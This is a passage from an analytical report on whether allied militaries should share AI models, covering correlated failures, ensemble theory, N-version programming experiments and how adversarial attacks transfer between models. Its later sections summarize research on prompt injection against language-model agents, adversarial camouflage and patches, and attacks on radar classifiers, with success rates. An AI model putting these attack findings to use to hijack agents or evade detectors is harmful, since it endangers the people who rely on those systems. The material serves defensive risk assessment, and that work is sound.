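Suppose one force finds drones with a camera and misses half of those that come in fog, while its ally listens for engines and misses half of those that come in high wind. Each condition affects a tenth of drones. If fog and high wind never coincide, the two forces never miss the same drone, which is better than if their misses were independent. If the conditions coincide for one drone in a hundred, the covariance between the forces' miss probabilities is zero, and both miss with probability 0.0025, as they would if their misses were independent. If the ally also used a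 camera and had the same trouble with fog, the probability would be 0.025. Two forces that want to catch each other's mistakes should therefore compare the conditions in which their models fail, as well as their overall scores.

Shared testing could undo some of this benefit. *The Effect of Testing* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs less diverse. If allies test their models against the same set of drones and fix the errors they find, the remaining faults will mostly be ones the shared test could not detect.

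How a coalition should spread differences among its AI systems depends on how many of them must work for the mission to succeed. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal method for some systems in which one success is enough. For systems that need two successes out of three, they found no simple rule that avoids assumptions nobody can check in practice.

### What an effective number leaves out

It is tempting to sum up a coalition's dependence in a single figure. The usual one is the effective number:

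effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of systems, and ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two of them, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The formula comes from the statistics of averages. Averaging n independent measurements makes the variance n times smaller than that of one measurement, but if every pair has correlation ρ, the variance shrinks only by the factor in the formula. With a correlation of 0.3, the systems of 32 members are equivalent to about 3 independent ones. Adding more members can never raise that number above 1/ρ, which is about 3.3.

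The formula assumes that all the systems are equally reliable and that every pair is equally correlated. More importantly, it describes how much an average varies, not the chance that every system fails.

| Five forces, each missing 0.05 of drones | All five miss | All five recognize the drone | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0000003 | 0.77 | 5 |
| Beta-factor, β = 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.79 | 3.6 |
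| Separately built, a tenth of drones hard | 0.003 | 0.90 | 1.7 |
| Identical | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 |

The beta-factor coalition has twice the effective number of the separately built one, yet its members more often all miss the same drone. Anyone who treated its effective number of 3.6 as a count of independent members would expect a complete miss about once in 50,000 drones, when the true figure is once in 200. Rare events that defeat every member hardly affect the correlation between pairs, but they account for nearly all the complete failures. Eckhardt and Lee similarly doubted that one correlation coefficient could capture the problem, because the chance of a shared error probably varies with the input. An effective number is a fair guide to how much five reports are worth when a headquarters averages them, but a poor guide to how often all five systems fail together.

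### When each ally gains and the group loses

All these comparisons hold each model's accuracy fixed. In practice, an ally usually adopts a shared model because it is more accurate than the ally's own. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a group can be worse off when all its members adopt the more accurate model, even if choosing it is in each member's interest.

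In their hiring example, two firms choose from the same candidates, taking turns in random order, and each hires the best remaining candidate on its list. A firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. If both use the algorithm, the firm that goes second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm uses its own staff's ranking instead, it gets a fresh judgement of everyone who is left.

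The theorem requires two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list must on average be better than the second candidate on that list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking, because that leaves better candidates available. Under these conditions, however accurate the human rankings are, there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer whatever the other does, even though the two firms together would hire better people if both relied on their staff's rankings.

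To prove this, Kleinberg and Raghavan set the algorithm's accuracy so that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm or with its own staff. When both firms use the algorithm, each therefore does only as well as a firm that relies on its staff against a rival with the algorithm. Each would do better if both relied on their staff, because its rival would be less accurate. Making the algorithm very slightly more accurate gives both firms a definite reason to adopt it, but their combined result is still lower than if both relied on their staff.

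The loss in their examples is small. It is about 4 per cent in one example with two firms and three candidates. In another, with three firms, each firm gets 0.551 when it could have had 0.552. Sharing makes no difference under one standard model of ranking errors, and under another it can be better with 15 candidates. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that, with any number of firms and sources of advice, the firms' own choices achieve at least half of the best possible total. This holds if no candidate has negative value and each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one.

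Two air forces could face the same choice if each had one reconnaissance flight to send to the most likely remaining site on a list of suspected missile launchers. The limit on the loss might not protect them. A good decoy looks more like a launcher than the real launcher does, so the ranking is more likely to be wrong than right, and Kleinberg and colleagues show that the loss has no upper limit if rankings can violate their condition without restriction. Unlike rival firms, allies can agree on who will use which list, but they would have to do so before each ministry separately bought the better product.

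### How much independence one dataset can give

An alliance that has pooled its data might hope to make its models fail independently by training several different ones on the pool. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, studied how far one dataset can produce several accurate models that are rarely all wrong about the same case. How well this works depends on why a model makes a mistake.

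One possible reason is that the data lack the relevant examples. If no picture in the pool shows a certain rare drone, nothing in the pool distinguishes it from a harmless object, and retraining will not help. More data will, but the amount needed grows with the logarithm of the reliability wanted. If one unit of data contains one picture of the drone on average, the chance that three units contain none is about 0.05. Reducing that chance to 0.0000003, the figure for five independent forces, takes about 15 units, or five times as much data. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no training method avoids the need for this extra data.

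Five allies would also have fifteen units if each had collected three. Suppose a model can learn to recognize the drone from one picture. If the allies train separately, all five miss the drone only when none of their collections contains it. If they pool their pictures and train one model, it also misses the drone only in that case, and otherwise every force recognizes it. For gaps in the data, pooling is therefore at least as good as keeping national collections apart, which is a point in favour of AUKUS pooling its sonobuoy recordings. The case for separate collections depends on errors that pooling spreads, such as one partner's wrong labels.

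A mistake can also come from the random choices made during training, such as the model's starting values. Retraining on the same data does help with these mistakes. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of a shared error falls exponentially with the number of models if the training method is stable. A method is stable if, once its random choices are fixed, its answer rarely depends on which sample of data it received. But stable methods need a lot of data. For a small group of models, Cohen and colleagues recommend giving each model its own part of the data instead.

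Eckhardt and Lee's arithmetic also applies when products share a base model, except that the chance variation is in the base model rather than in how hard the drone is to detect. Suppose that one base model in ten has a blind spot that makes each product built on it miss a certain drone half the time, and that the other nine cause no misses. The probability that five products all miss the drone is 0.0000003 if they use five separately trained base models, but about 0.003 if they share one, even if five firms adapted it separately. Cohen and colleagues add that repeating only the adaptation will not generally fix such a blind spot.

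### An enemy who chooses the input

Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution, and the figures for the five forces rest on the same assumption. It is reasonable for weather and ordinary traffic, but an enemy who has found a drone that the model misses will send that drone every time. Eckhardt and Lee observe that if every input comes from the set on which a program fails, the program is "totally unreliable", however small that set is.

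The same probabilities then measure how long the enemy has to search. Suppose the enemy has captured copies of all five models and tests designs on them at random. Finding a design that gets past all five takes an average of 20 attempts if the models are identical, 320 if they are the separately built models in the table, and about three million if they fail independently. A competent enemy would not search at random and would need far fewer attempts, but models that differ would still take more work to defeat.

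If the coalition has to defend all five bases, using different models makes it easier for the enemy to find a drone that gets through, because the drone only has to beat one of the five. If the models are independent, a random search finds such a drone in four or five attempts. Using different models therefore protects a coalition whose members watch for one another, but it can weaken a coalition in which a single breach is fatal.

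Sharing a model left the expected number of misses at 0.25 against random drones, but it raises that number against a drone designed to beat the model. If all five forces share the model, such a drone causes five misses. If their models are independent, a drone designed to beat one of them causes about 1.2 expected misses, because one miss is certain and each of the other four forces has a 0.05 chance of missing.

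Sharing may also attract more attacks. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a deliberate attacker can choose what chance would determine in an accident, and that a widely shared model is an attractive target. In their analysis, the unavoidable part of the risk grows with the number of users if the attacker's reward grows with that number and the cost of the attack does not. Both conditions seem to hold for an enemy laboratory working on a model that half of NATO uses.

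The figure of 1.2 is based on the assumption that a drone designed to fool one model is no more likely than any other drone to fool the others. If such a drone often fools the other models too, allies with different models could do almost as badly as allies with the same one. Only experiments can show how often a drone designed to fool one model also fools others.

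## Experiments with separately written programs and model ensembles

Separately built systems tend to fail together because some inputs are harder than others, but Eckhardt and Lee's theorem does not show how often this happens. In the 1980s, software engineers tried to measure it for multi-version programming (also called N-version programming). In this method, several teams write the same program without consulting one another, a computer runs every version on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority answer will hardly ever be wrong.

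### Twenty-seven programs for one missile defence

The best-known measurement comes from *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), in which 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar reflections, checks them against fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. All the students worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had cleared of most ambiguities. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

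Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they trusted. They estimated that this equalled about twenty years of real use. Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on slightly under 1 per cent of inputs.

The test for independence uses each program's own failure rate, p. If the programs fail independently, the chance that none fails on a given input is the product of all the (1 − p) terms. The chance that exactly one fails is a similar sum of products, and the remaining probability is the chance that two or more fail. For these programs, independence predicts that two or more would fail on about 127 of the million inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual count was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction;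 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but it can go wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as 0. Neither mistake came from the specification. The students didn't pick them up from classmates either, since the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all appeared at both universities.

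A shared fault did not always produce shared failures. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made two or more of them fail on the same input only eight times. Some programs also failed together because of faults that looked unrelated. Allies who want to know whether their models fail together would therefore learn more by running them on the same inputs than by comparing lists of known defects.

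### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of multi-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment for years. They said that the students in it had written small programs casually, with too little testing and no proper rules to keep the students apart, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

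In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that nobody at UCLA had tested for independence. The UCLA researchers had counted identical faults, but a vote fails when several programs are wrong on the same input, whatever the reason. UCLA's 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams little room to differ. Knight and Leveson defended the isolation of their own programmers by noting that some in the 1986 experiment had been 3,000 miles apart and had never met.

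The reply is convincing on the main point. In the critics' own figures, testing after acceptance found five more faults, two of them an identical pair. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they weakly suggest the opposite of what the critics claimed, and they fit the earlier argument that shared testing removes individual faults and leaves common ones. The complaint about students is stronger. Knight and Leveson conceded that professionals might produce different results, though they saw no reason to expect fewer coincident failures.

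Other researchers soon repeated the finding. A team led by David Eckhardt of NASA collected 20 programs from four universities for *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The experiment's development method was close to the one used at UCLA, and one of the critics, John Kelly, was on the team. According to Knight and Leveson, its results also contradicted the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

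### Voting still helped

Knight and Leveson had never said that multi-version programming was useless, and their reply gives the failure rates before and after voting. In their own experiment, the average program failed on 0.0007 of inputs and the average group of three on 0.00004, about one-seventeenth as many. In the NASA experiment, voting cut the rate from 0.006 to 0.0002, one-thirtieth of the original. Voting helped a great deal in both experiments, but if the programs in Knight and Leveson's had failed independently, groups of three would have failed on only about 0.000001 of inputs, around one-fortieth of the actual rate.

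Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures must be extremely rare, no experiment can establish that separately written versions of a program fail independently. An alliance would have the same problem with a failure it expects in one of every three million drones.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI in place of the students. Five agent systems running various language models wrote programs in three programming languages from the original specification. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test, and 27 of those never failed in a million cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. The gap would have been much wider without one program that failed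 10,469 times, which raised the number of coincidences expected by chance. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, there were 419 coincident failures, compared with about 3 expected.

Most of these failures had the same cause. Under the specification, the program must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger. This mistake appeared in all three languages and across several agent systems.

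Groups of three programs, deciding by majority vote, failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for single programs. This comparison overstates the benefit of voting, though Ron and colleagues take it as strong evidence for the method. One very unreliable program accounts for more than half of all the single-program failures, and any two sound programs will outvote it. Voting could not have improved on any of the 27 programs that never failed. No group failed more than 419 times, and the counts are what one would expect if eighteen programs all failed on the same 419 inputs, since any group with two of them would fail on those inputs too.

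### Why averaging helps

An ensemble is a group of machine-learning models whose outputs are combined. In *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994), Krogh and Vedelsby derived an exact formula for how much accuracy an ensemble gains by averaging its members' numerical estimates.

Let f be the true value, Vᵢ the estimate of member i, and V̄ the average estimate. Each member's error splits into two parts:

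Vᵢ − f = (Vᵢ − V̄) + (V̄ − f)

Squaring this produces the squares of both parts plus a cross term, 2(Vᵢ − V̄)(V̄ − f). Over the whole group the cross term averages to zero, because deviations from an average always cancel out. What remains, after rearrangement, is:

(V̄ − f)² = average of (Vᵢ − f)² − average of (Vᵢ − V̄)²

group error = average error − disagreement

Suppose a drone is flying at 100 metres and three allied models estimate its altitude as 94, 103 and 109. Their squared errors are 36, 9 and 81, with an average of 42. The average estimate is 102, and the models' disagreement, measured as the average squared distance from that estimate, is 38 (the average of 64, 1 and 49). The squared error of the average estimate is 42 − 38, or 4. If the estimates had instead been 104, 106 and 108, their average squared error would have been slightly lower, at about 39. But all three would have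 been too high, their disagreement would have been under 3, and the squared error of the average estimate would have been 36.

Disagreement is never negative, so the average is never worse than the typical member, though it can easily be worse than the best one. If one model had predicted exactly 100, no average could have improved on it.

Disagreement among models is a useful warning because a headquarters can measure it without knowing the true height. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that when an ensemble's members disagree widely, their average error must be large. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because three models can all output the same wrong height, such as 106.

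### The trouble with measuring diversity

The formula applies only to squared errors and simple averages. A model that classifies an object as a "launcher" or a "lorry" produces a label, and a group of such models usually combines its labels by voting. Researchers have proposed dozens of measures of diversity for voting groups, hoping that more diverse groups would be more accurate.

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten measures of diversity and doubted that they were much use for building ensembles in practice. In one of their examples, two of three models are always right and the third is always wrong, so the majority vote is always right. Replacing one of the good models with a copy of the bad one makes the vote always wrong, yet a common diversity measure, based on how evenly the members split, gives both groups the highest possible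 score.

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, explain this more generally. For many ways of scoring errors, and with the right rule for combining outputs, they proved that apart from unavoidable noise:

expected error = average bias + average variance − diversity

Bias is the error that would remain if one averaged a model over many possible training sets, and variance is how much its answers change from one training set to another. Diversity always reduces the error of a group of models, but a change that increases diversity may increase bias and variance by more. In one test on handwritten digits, a group of small neural networks was more diverse than a group of larger ones but still did worse because its members were weaker.

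Wood and colleagues proved that when models vote on right-or-wrong answers, any formula of this kind must use the correct answers, because disagreement can help or hurt the vote depending on which models are right. An alliance therefore needs test cases with known answers to certify that its models are safely diverse. Counting how often they disagree in service isn't enough.

### Which differences matter most

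Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 image-recognition models to find out which differences in training make models' errors overlap less. They paired one standard model with each of the others. Errors overlapped most when the second model differed only in its random starting values. The overlap was smaller with different training settings, smaller still with a different model architecture, and even smaller with a different training objective on the same pictures, such as learning to recognize altered copies of one picture instead of learning fixed labels. Models trained on different datasets had the least overlap.

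Two models with accuracies of 76.5 and 75.5 per cent reached 83.4 per cent when combined, because they had learned different things. In another comparison, a model trained on captioned pictures from the web was better with man-made objects, while the standard model was better with nature. Even much weaker models could improve a strong one if their training was different enough. However, the ranking of pairs by overlap doesn't cleanly separate the effects of dataset and objective, because the pairs with the least overlap tended to differ in both.

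This matters for AUKUS, whose members pool their sonobuoy recordings. Models trained on one pool can differ in every other way but still share their training data, which seems to matter most. Pooling still protects against gaps in the data, as the earlier arithmetic showed. Three navies' recordings of the same submarines may also differ much less than two collections of web pictures, so training on them separately might add less independence. But an alliance that pools its data and relies on different architectures for independence will probably get too little of it.

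How independently programs written by language models fail depends far more on the choice of model than on the instructions. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. Voting among five programs from different models delivered 44 per cent of the improvement that would be possible if the programs failed independently, compared with 24 per cent for five programs from a single model. Mixing programming languages helped a little, and mixing prompts hardly helped at all. Three military staffs that use the same model with differently worded instructions should therefore not expect much independence between their systems' failures.

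The dependence was stronger on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. On these, 72 per cent of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain, compared with 66 per cent on ordinary inputs. In one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most of these patterns came from the same mistaken approach.

Stronger models had more distinctive failures in this study, but in the simulated financial markets described earlier, stronger models behaved more alike. The two tasks are so different that both results could be right. Nogueira and colleagues also left out the largest frontier models.

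### Mixed groups of language models

A defence ministry will want to know whether a mixture of models beats a single excellent model, which is harder than beating the average model. Two studies from late 2026 tested this with exam-style questions. *From Small to Large* (2026) covers twelve models on medical questions, and *BioEVAL* (2026) covers bioengineering. The table compares both studies with the image and programming experiments.

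| Experiment | Best single model | Best group | Share of the single model's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, two image models | 76.5% (better of the two) | 83.4% | 29% |
| *From Small to Large*, four models | 88.3% | 89.4% | 9% |
| *BioEVAL*, five models | 90.0% | 92.5% | 25% |
| Nogueira and colleagues, programs from two models | 98% | 97% | None |

The figures for the two sets of exam questions are upper limits, because the researchers in both studies tried many combinations and reported the one that did best on those same questions, which nobody could have picked in advance. The gain in *BioEVAL* is about nine extra correct answers out of 359. When all twelve medical models voted, they scored 88.0 per cent, no better than the best one alone, at ten times the cost. *From Small to Large* instead recommends consulting a second model when the first is unsure.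 That would save money, but it wouldn't help with the inflatable launcher, which the model labelled with high confidence.

Researchers have also tried richer methods than voting, and they disagree about whether mixing models helps. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reported that a group of open models that drafted and then combined answers outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test of chat quality. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) found that combining several answers from one strong model often worked better than mixing models, particularly when the models in the mixture varied in quality. By contrast, *Mixture-of-Models* (2026) compared a mixed group with its best member alone, using the same voting procedure for both, and attributed the group's gain to the mixture.

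*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) offers an explanation that would fit all of these results. Its method favours answers that are probable under both models, and it beat the better model on most tasks. The paper suggests that combining models helps most when both are moderately good at the same examples, and helps little when one already succeeds or both fail. A small country's weaker model may therefore add nothing to an ally's excellent one on most days, and if both models misidentify a decoy, voting cannot correct the error.

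### When nobody combines the answers

In all these experiments, every program or model receives the same input, and the outputs are combined before anyone acts on them. Allies often work separately, with each air force running its own model on its own input and acting on the result.

In Krogh and Vedelsby's formula, disagreement reduces the error only if someone averages the estimates. Suppose three allied batteries fire at the drone using their own estimates of 94, 103 and 109 metres. Their average squared error is 42. The squared error falls to 4 only if a headquarters averages the three estimates and sends back 102 in time. Without that step, the allies get the average performance of their models, and if that were all they cared about, they would do better to give everyone the best model.

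Keeping different models is meant to stop all the allies from failing at once, and the accuracy scores above don't measure that. Twelve models voting together could be only as accurate as the best single model and still be much less likely to all be wrong about the same question. The experiments may also exaggerate how closely allies' failures would coincide, because two aircraft rarely see a target from the same angle, and even identical models can give different answers to different pictures.

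Allies could get some of the benefit of an ensemble by sending one another the picture along with the label a model gave it. A second country's model could then examine the same evidence before anyone fires. If the message contains only the word "launcher" and a position, the second model cannot check the identification. Sending pictures takes more bandwidth and time, and governments that keep their sensors' capabilities secret may refuse.

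## Experiments with hostile inputs that fool more than one model

Researchers call hostile inputs "adversarial inputs", and their experiments measure how often an input made to fool one model also fools others. Many of these inputs are photographs with changes too faint for a person to notice. An attacker who has a copy of one model can calculate which changes will mislead it most, then use the altered photograph against models the attacker can't access.

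The transfer rate from model A to model B is the share of the inputs fooling A that also fool B. Suppose again that five allied forces use different models to spot drones, and that an enemy builds a drone that one of the models misses. The chance that each of the other four also misses it is the transfer rate, so the expected number of misses is one plus four times that rate. The earlier figure of 1.2 misses assumed a rate of 5 per cent, and the number rises to 1.4 at 10 per cent, 2.6 at 40 per cent and 4.2 at 80 per cent. Experiments have found transfer rates across nearly the whole range.

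A high transfer rate doesn't prove that two models share a weakness. If 80 per cent of all attacks fool model B, 80 per cent of the attacks that fool model A will also fool B, even if their weaknesses are unrelated. The fair comparison is between B's error rate on attacks that fooled A and its error rate on attacks that failed against A.

### Why attacks transfer

By 2013 researchers had noticed that pictures altered to fool one neural network often fooled others, including networks that had a different number of layers or were trained on different pictures. This was a surprise because the alterations looked like noise and seemed to depend on the details of a single network.

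In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how far the weak spots of two models overlap. They attacked a practice model with many independent changes to pictures of handwritten digits, then tried the same changes on a target model. With two simple networks, an average of 44 changes per picture fooled the practice model, and 25 of these also fooled the target. Random combinations of the changes fooled the target 89 per cent of the time. With two convolutional networks, which are designed for images, only about 2 in 15 changes carried over, but random combinations still fooled the target 63 per cent of the time.

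Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far an attack must alter a picture before a model's label changes. For one pair of networks, the attack had to alter the picture by 1.64 units to change the practice model's label and by only about 0.32 more to change the target's. Retraining the target on attacked pictures widened that gap to just 0.63, so an attacker who overshoots a little will usually fool both models. But the researchers also built a set of digits on which attacks did not carry over between two simple kinds of model.

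*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes an explanation for why one attack can fool several models. A model learns any pattern that helps it predict the label, including faint ones that people can't see. Many of these patterns are fragile, so a small change to the picture can reverse them. Two models trained on similar pictures will probably learn many of the same fragile patterns, and an attack that reverses them will fool both.

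To test whether models learn from faint patterns that people don't notice, researchers altered pictures slightly so that a standard model mistook each class for another, then changed the labels to match the mistakes. All the dogs might be labelled "cats", for example, while still looking like dogs to a person. A new model trained only on these pictures labelled 44 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing among the ten classes. The features people could see had all pointed to the wrong labels in training, so the model must have learned from the faint patterns. When the researchers repeated the training with five model architectures, those that learned best from the altered pictures were also fooled most often by attacks designed for the original model.

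Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial inputs have other causes, but their account still gives an alliance particular reason to worry about pooled data. If one partner's cameras leave a faint trace in every picture of a launcher, all the models trained on the pool may learn to rely on that trace, and doing so will improve their scores in ordinary tests.

### A winning strategy against Go programs

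Attacks that a person can see and understand also transfer between models. The program KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained only to exploit KataGo. The opponent leads KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captures the ring, a danger that human players avoid easily. The trick worked even when KataGo searched ten million steps per move.

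The same opponent also beat separately trained Go programs without further training, though less often than it beat KataGo. An expert player on the research team then learned the strategy and used it without computer help to beat a range of top programs convincingly. The most likely explanation is that the programs all had much the same weakness, but the automated opponent's play was tailored to KataGo. If so, the transfer rate of an automated attack can understate the danger from an enemy who works out why it succeeds.

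KataGo's developer retrained the program on examples of the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that an updated opponent won 65 per cent of its games against the retrained version. The developer then added examples of the new attack, and another opponent won 56 per cent against the next version, which had much more search time. Both rates are lower than the original attack's, so retraining helped somewhat. A correction to a model that allies share might likewise stop only the attacks its engineers had already collected.

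### Planted instructions for language models

A language model working as an agent may follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in an email. Researchers call this prompt injection. An AI assistant that summarizes captured documents for military staff would face this risk every day.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested software-written injections on agents that handled email, payments, travel bookings and chat. The better of two methods succeeded 45 per cent of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but injections developed on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. Even when the software developed injections directly against GPT-5, it succeeded only about 5 per cent of the time. The failure to transfer was therefore at least partly because GPT-5 was harder to fool, and not entirely because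 the models differed in design or training data.

Attacks transfer much better from robust models to less robust ones. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), injections that hijacked GPT-5, the strongest model, also hijacked other models 82.5 per cent of the time on average, and the rate for Claude Sonnet 3.7 was 90 per cent. Injections that hijacked the less robust DeepSeek-R1 transferred only 39.1 per cent of the time. Part of the 82.5 per cent may reflect the other models' general weakness to injections. Even so, an attack built for a larger partner's model will probably also work on an ally's different, weaker model. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and their rates may differ.

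A ministry can also give a commercial model its own secret instructions, known as a system prompt. Hofer and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew how the agent was set up, so they did not test whether secrecy helps. They did test injections written without knowledge of the user's task, and these worked on new tasks and in unfamiliar settings. Such injections may not depend much on the wording of the system prompt either, so keeping it secret looks like weak protection.

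### Camouflage, radar and sonar

In simulation, camouflage designed to fool one vehicle detector often fools others too. *Targeted Adversarial Camouflage Texture for Fooling Object Detectors via Native Supervision Redirection* reports a test of a paint pattern designed against one detector, YOLOv3, and rendered on a computer model of a car. Three detectors with other architectures missed the car more than 80 per cent of the time. All of them were trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, which the paper gives as one reason for the transfer. However, the figures include cars that the detectors would have missed anyway. Random noise also worked better than one rival camouflage design against some detectors, so some of the effect may come from the car looking strange.

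An attack that works on digital images can fail completely in real conditions. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), most of them from the RAND Corporation, tested patches on four versions of one detector, all with the same COCO pre-training. Pasting a patch into image files cut one version's accuracy score from 0.71 to 0.02, largely because the detector reported vehicles that weren't there. A random patch of the same size had no effect on that version. The team then printed patches four feet square, fixed them to a Jeep or laid them along its route in the Californian desert, and filmed from a drone, mostly at 400 feet. They found no frame in the 22 film sequences in which a patch worked. Size seems to have been the main problem, since shrinking a digital patch to 89.5 per cent of its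 size cancelled its effect.

Later work had more success at lower altitude. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, filmed cars from about 40 and 60 metres with printed patterns on or around them. The detector's confidence fell to between 20 and 75 per cent of its normal level. Patterns around the car had worked best in digital tests, but patterns on the roof worked best outdoors. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) also reports that patches deceived aerial detectors in scaled-down physical tests. These results show that printed patches can work from the air, but Woo and Lee had full access to their detector and did not try the patterns on another. The RAND team ran all four of its models on the desert film, but no attack succeeded, so the test could not show whether a successful attack would transfer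 between models.

Viewing angle also affects how well an attack works. *SAR-AE-SFP* (2024) tested altered radar images of a T-72 tank on ten classification models. The average success rate was 84 per cent from the most favourable range of directions and 48 per cent from the least favourable. Two aircraft with identical models might therefore disagree about a disguised tank if they approached it from different sides. Changing the model did less to stop the attack, and some altered images worked better on other models than on the one they were made for.

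The evidence is thinnest for sonar, where AUKUS has gone furthest in sharing models. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024) surveys several attacks on sonar classifiers, but no one seems to have published a measurement of how often such attacks transfer from one model to another.

### Whether a mixed group of models resists

Allies could run several models on the same picture and take the majority label. If an enemy has a copy of only one of three models, the benefit depends on how often attacks that fool that model also fool the others. If they fool each of the other two 10 per cent of the time, the majority label is wrong at most 20 per cent of the time. If that rate is 80 per cent, the label is wrong at least 80 per cent of the time. A headquarters could require all three models to identify a launcher before anyone fires at it. That would make decoys less effective,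 but an enemy could then hide a real launcher by fooling only one model.

*Explaining and Harnessing* (2014), an early paper on adversarial inputs, found that averaging several models did not significantly reduce their vulnerability. Ilyas and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Warren He and others, which found that combining weak defences does not produce a strong one. An enemy who has every model in the group can search for an input that fools them all, and the closeness that Tramèr and colleagues measured suggests that such inputs will often exist.

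A mixed group of models resists hostile inputs better if the enemy cannot obtain all of them. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) tested attacks on programs that remove background noise from speech. Attacks prepared on several similar models at once made a model outside the set perform slightly worse, but its output remained intelligible. These attacks used only changes that people cannot hear, and an enemy jamming a radio would have no reason to keep its interference inaudible. An alliance might still gain something by keeping one model secret and using it only as a check.

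### Which kinds of sharing raise the risk most

The risk is greatest when allies use the same weights, because an attack that fools one copy will also fool the others unless a difference in angle, sensor or settings prevents it.

Shared training data is probably the next most important factor. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on eleven models that identify vehicles in radar images. When the attacker's practice model was trained on the same real radar images as the targets, the best attack succeeded about 80 per cent of the time on average. When it was trained only on simulated images, the figure was about 40 per cent. The team, from China's National University of Defense Technology, reasoned that an attacker can always simulate radar images of its own vehicles. Keeping the real images secret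 therefore roughly halves the attacker's success rate. If allies have pooled their data, a leak from any one of them could expose all of them to the higher rate.

Sharing data for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, can also make attacks transfer between models. *ThinkTrap* (2025) describes prompts that tie up a language model by making it write extremely long answers. These prompts transferred poorly between variants of Meta's Llama, but well between models fine-tuned on the same DeepSeek-R1 dataset. If allies bought different base models but fine-tuned them all on one NATO dataset, they could lose some of the independence that comes from using different models.

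The results for a shared base model are less consistent. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) tested hostile text on 16 models that accept both pictures and text, and found some indication that it transferred better between models with the same underlying language model. Earlier researchers had found that hostile pictures did not transfer within the same collection of models. The common origin of the Llama variants in *ThinkTrap* also did little to help the attack transfer. A shared base model seems to matter, but how much varies with the attack and with how much later training has changed each product.

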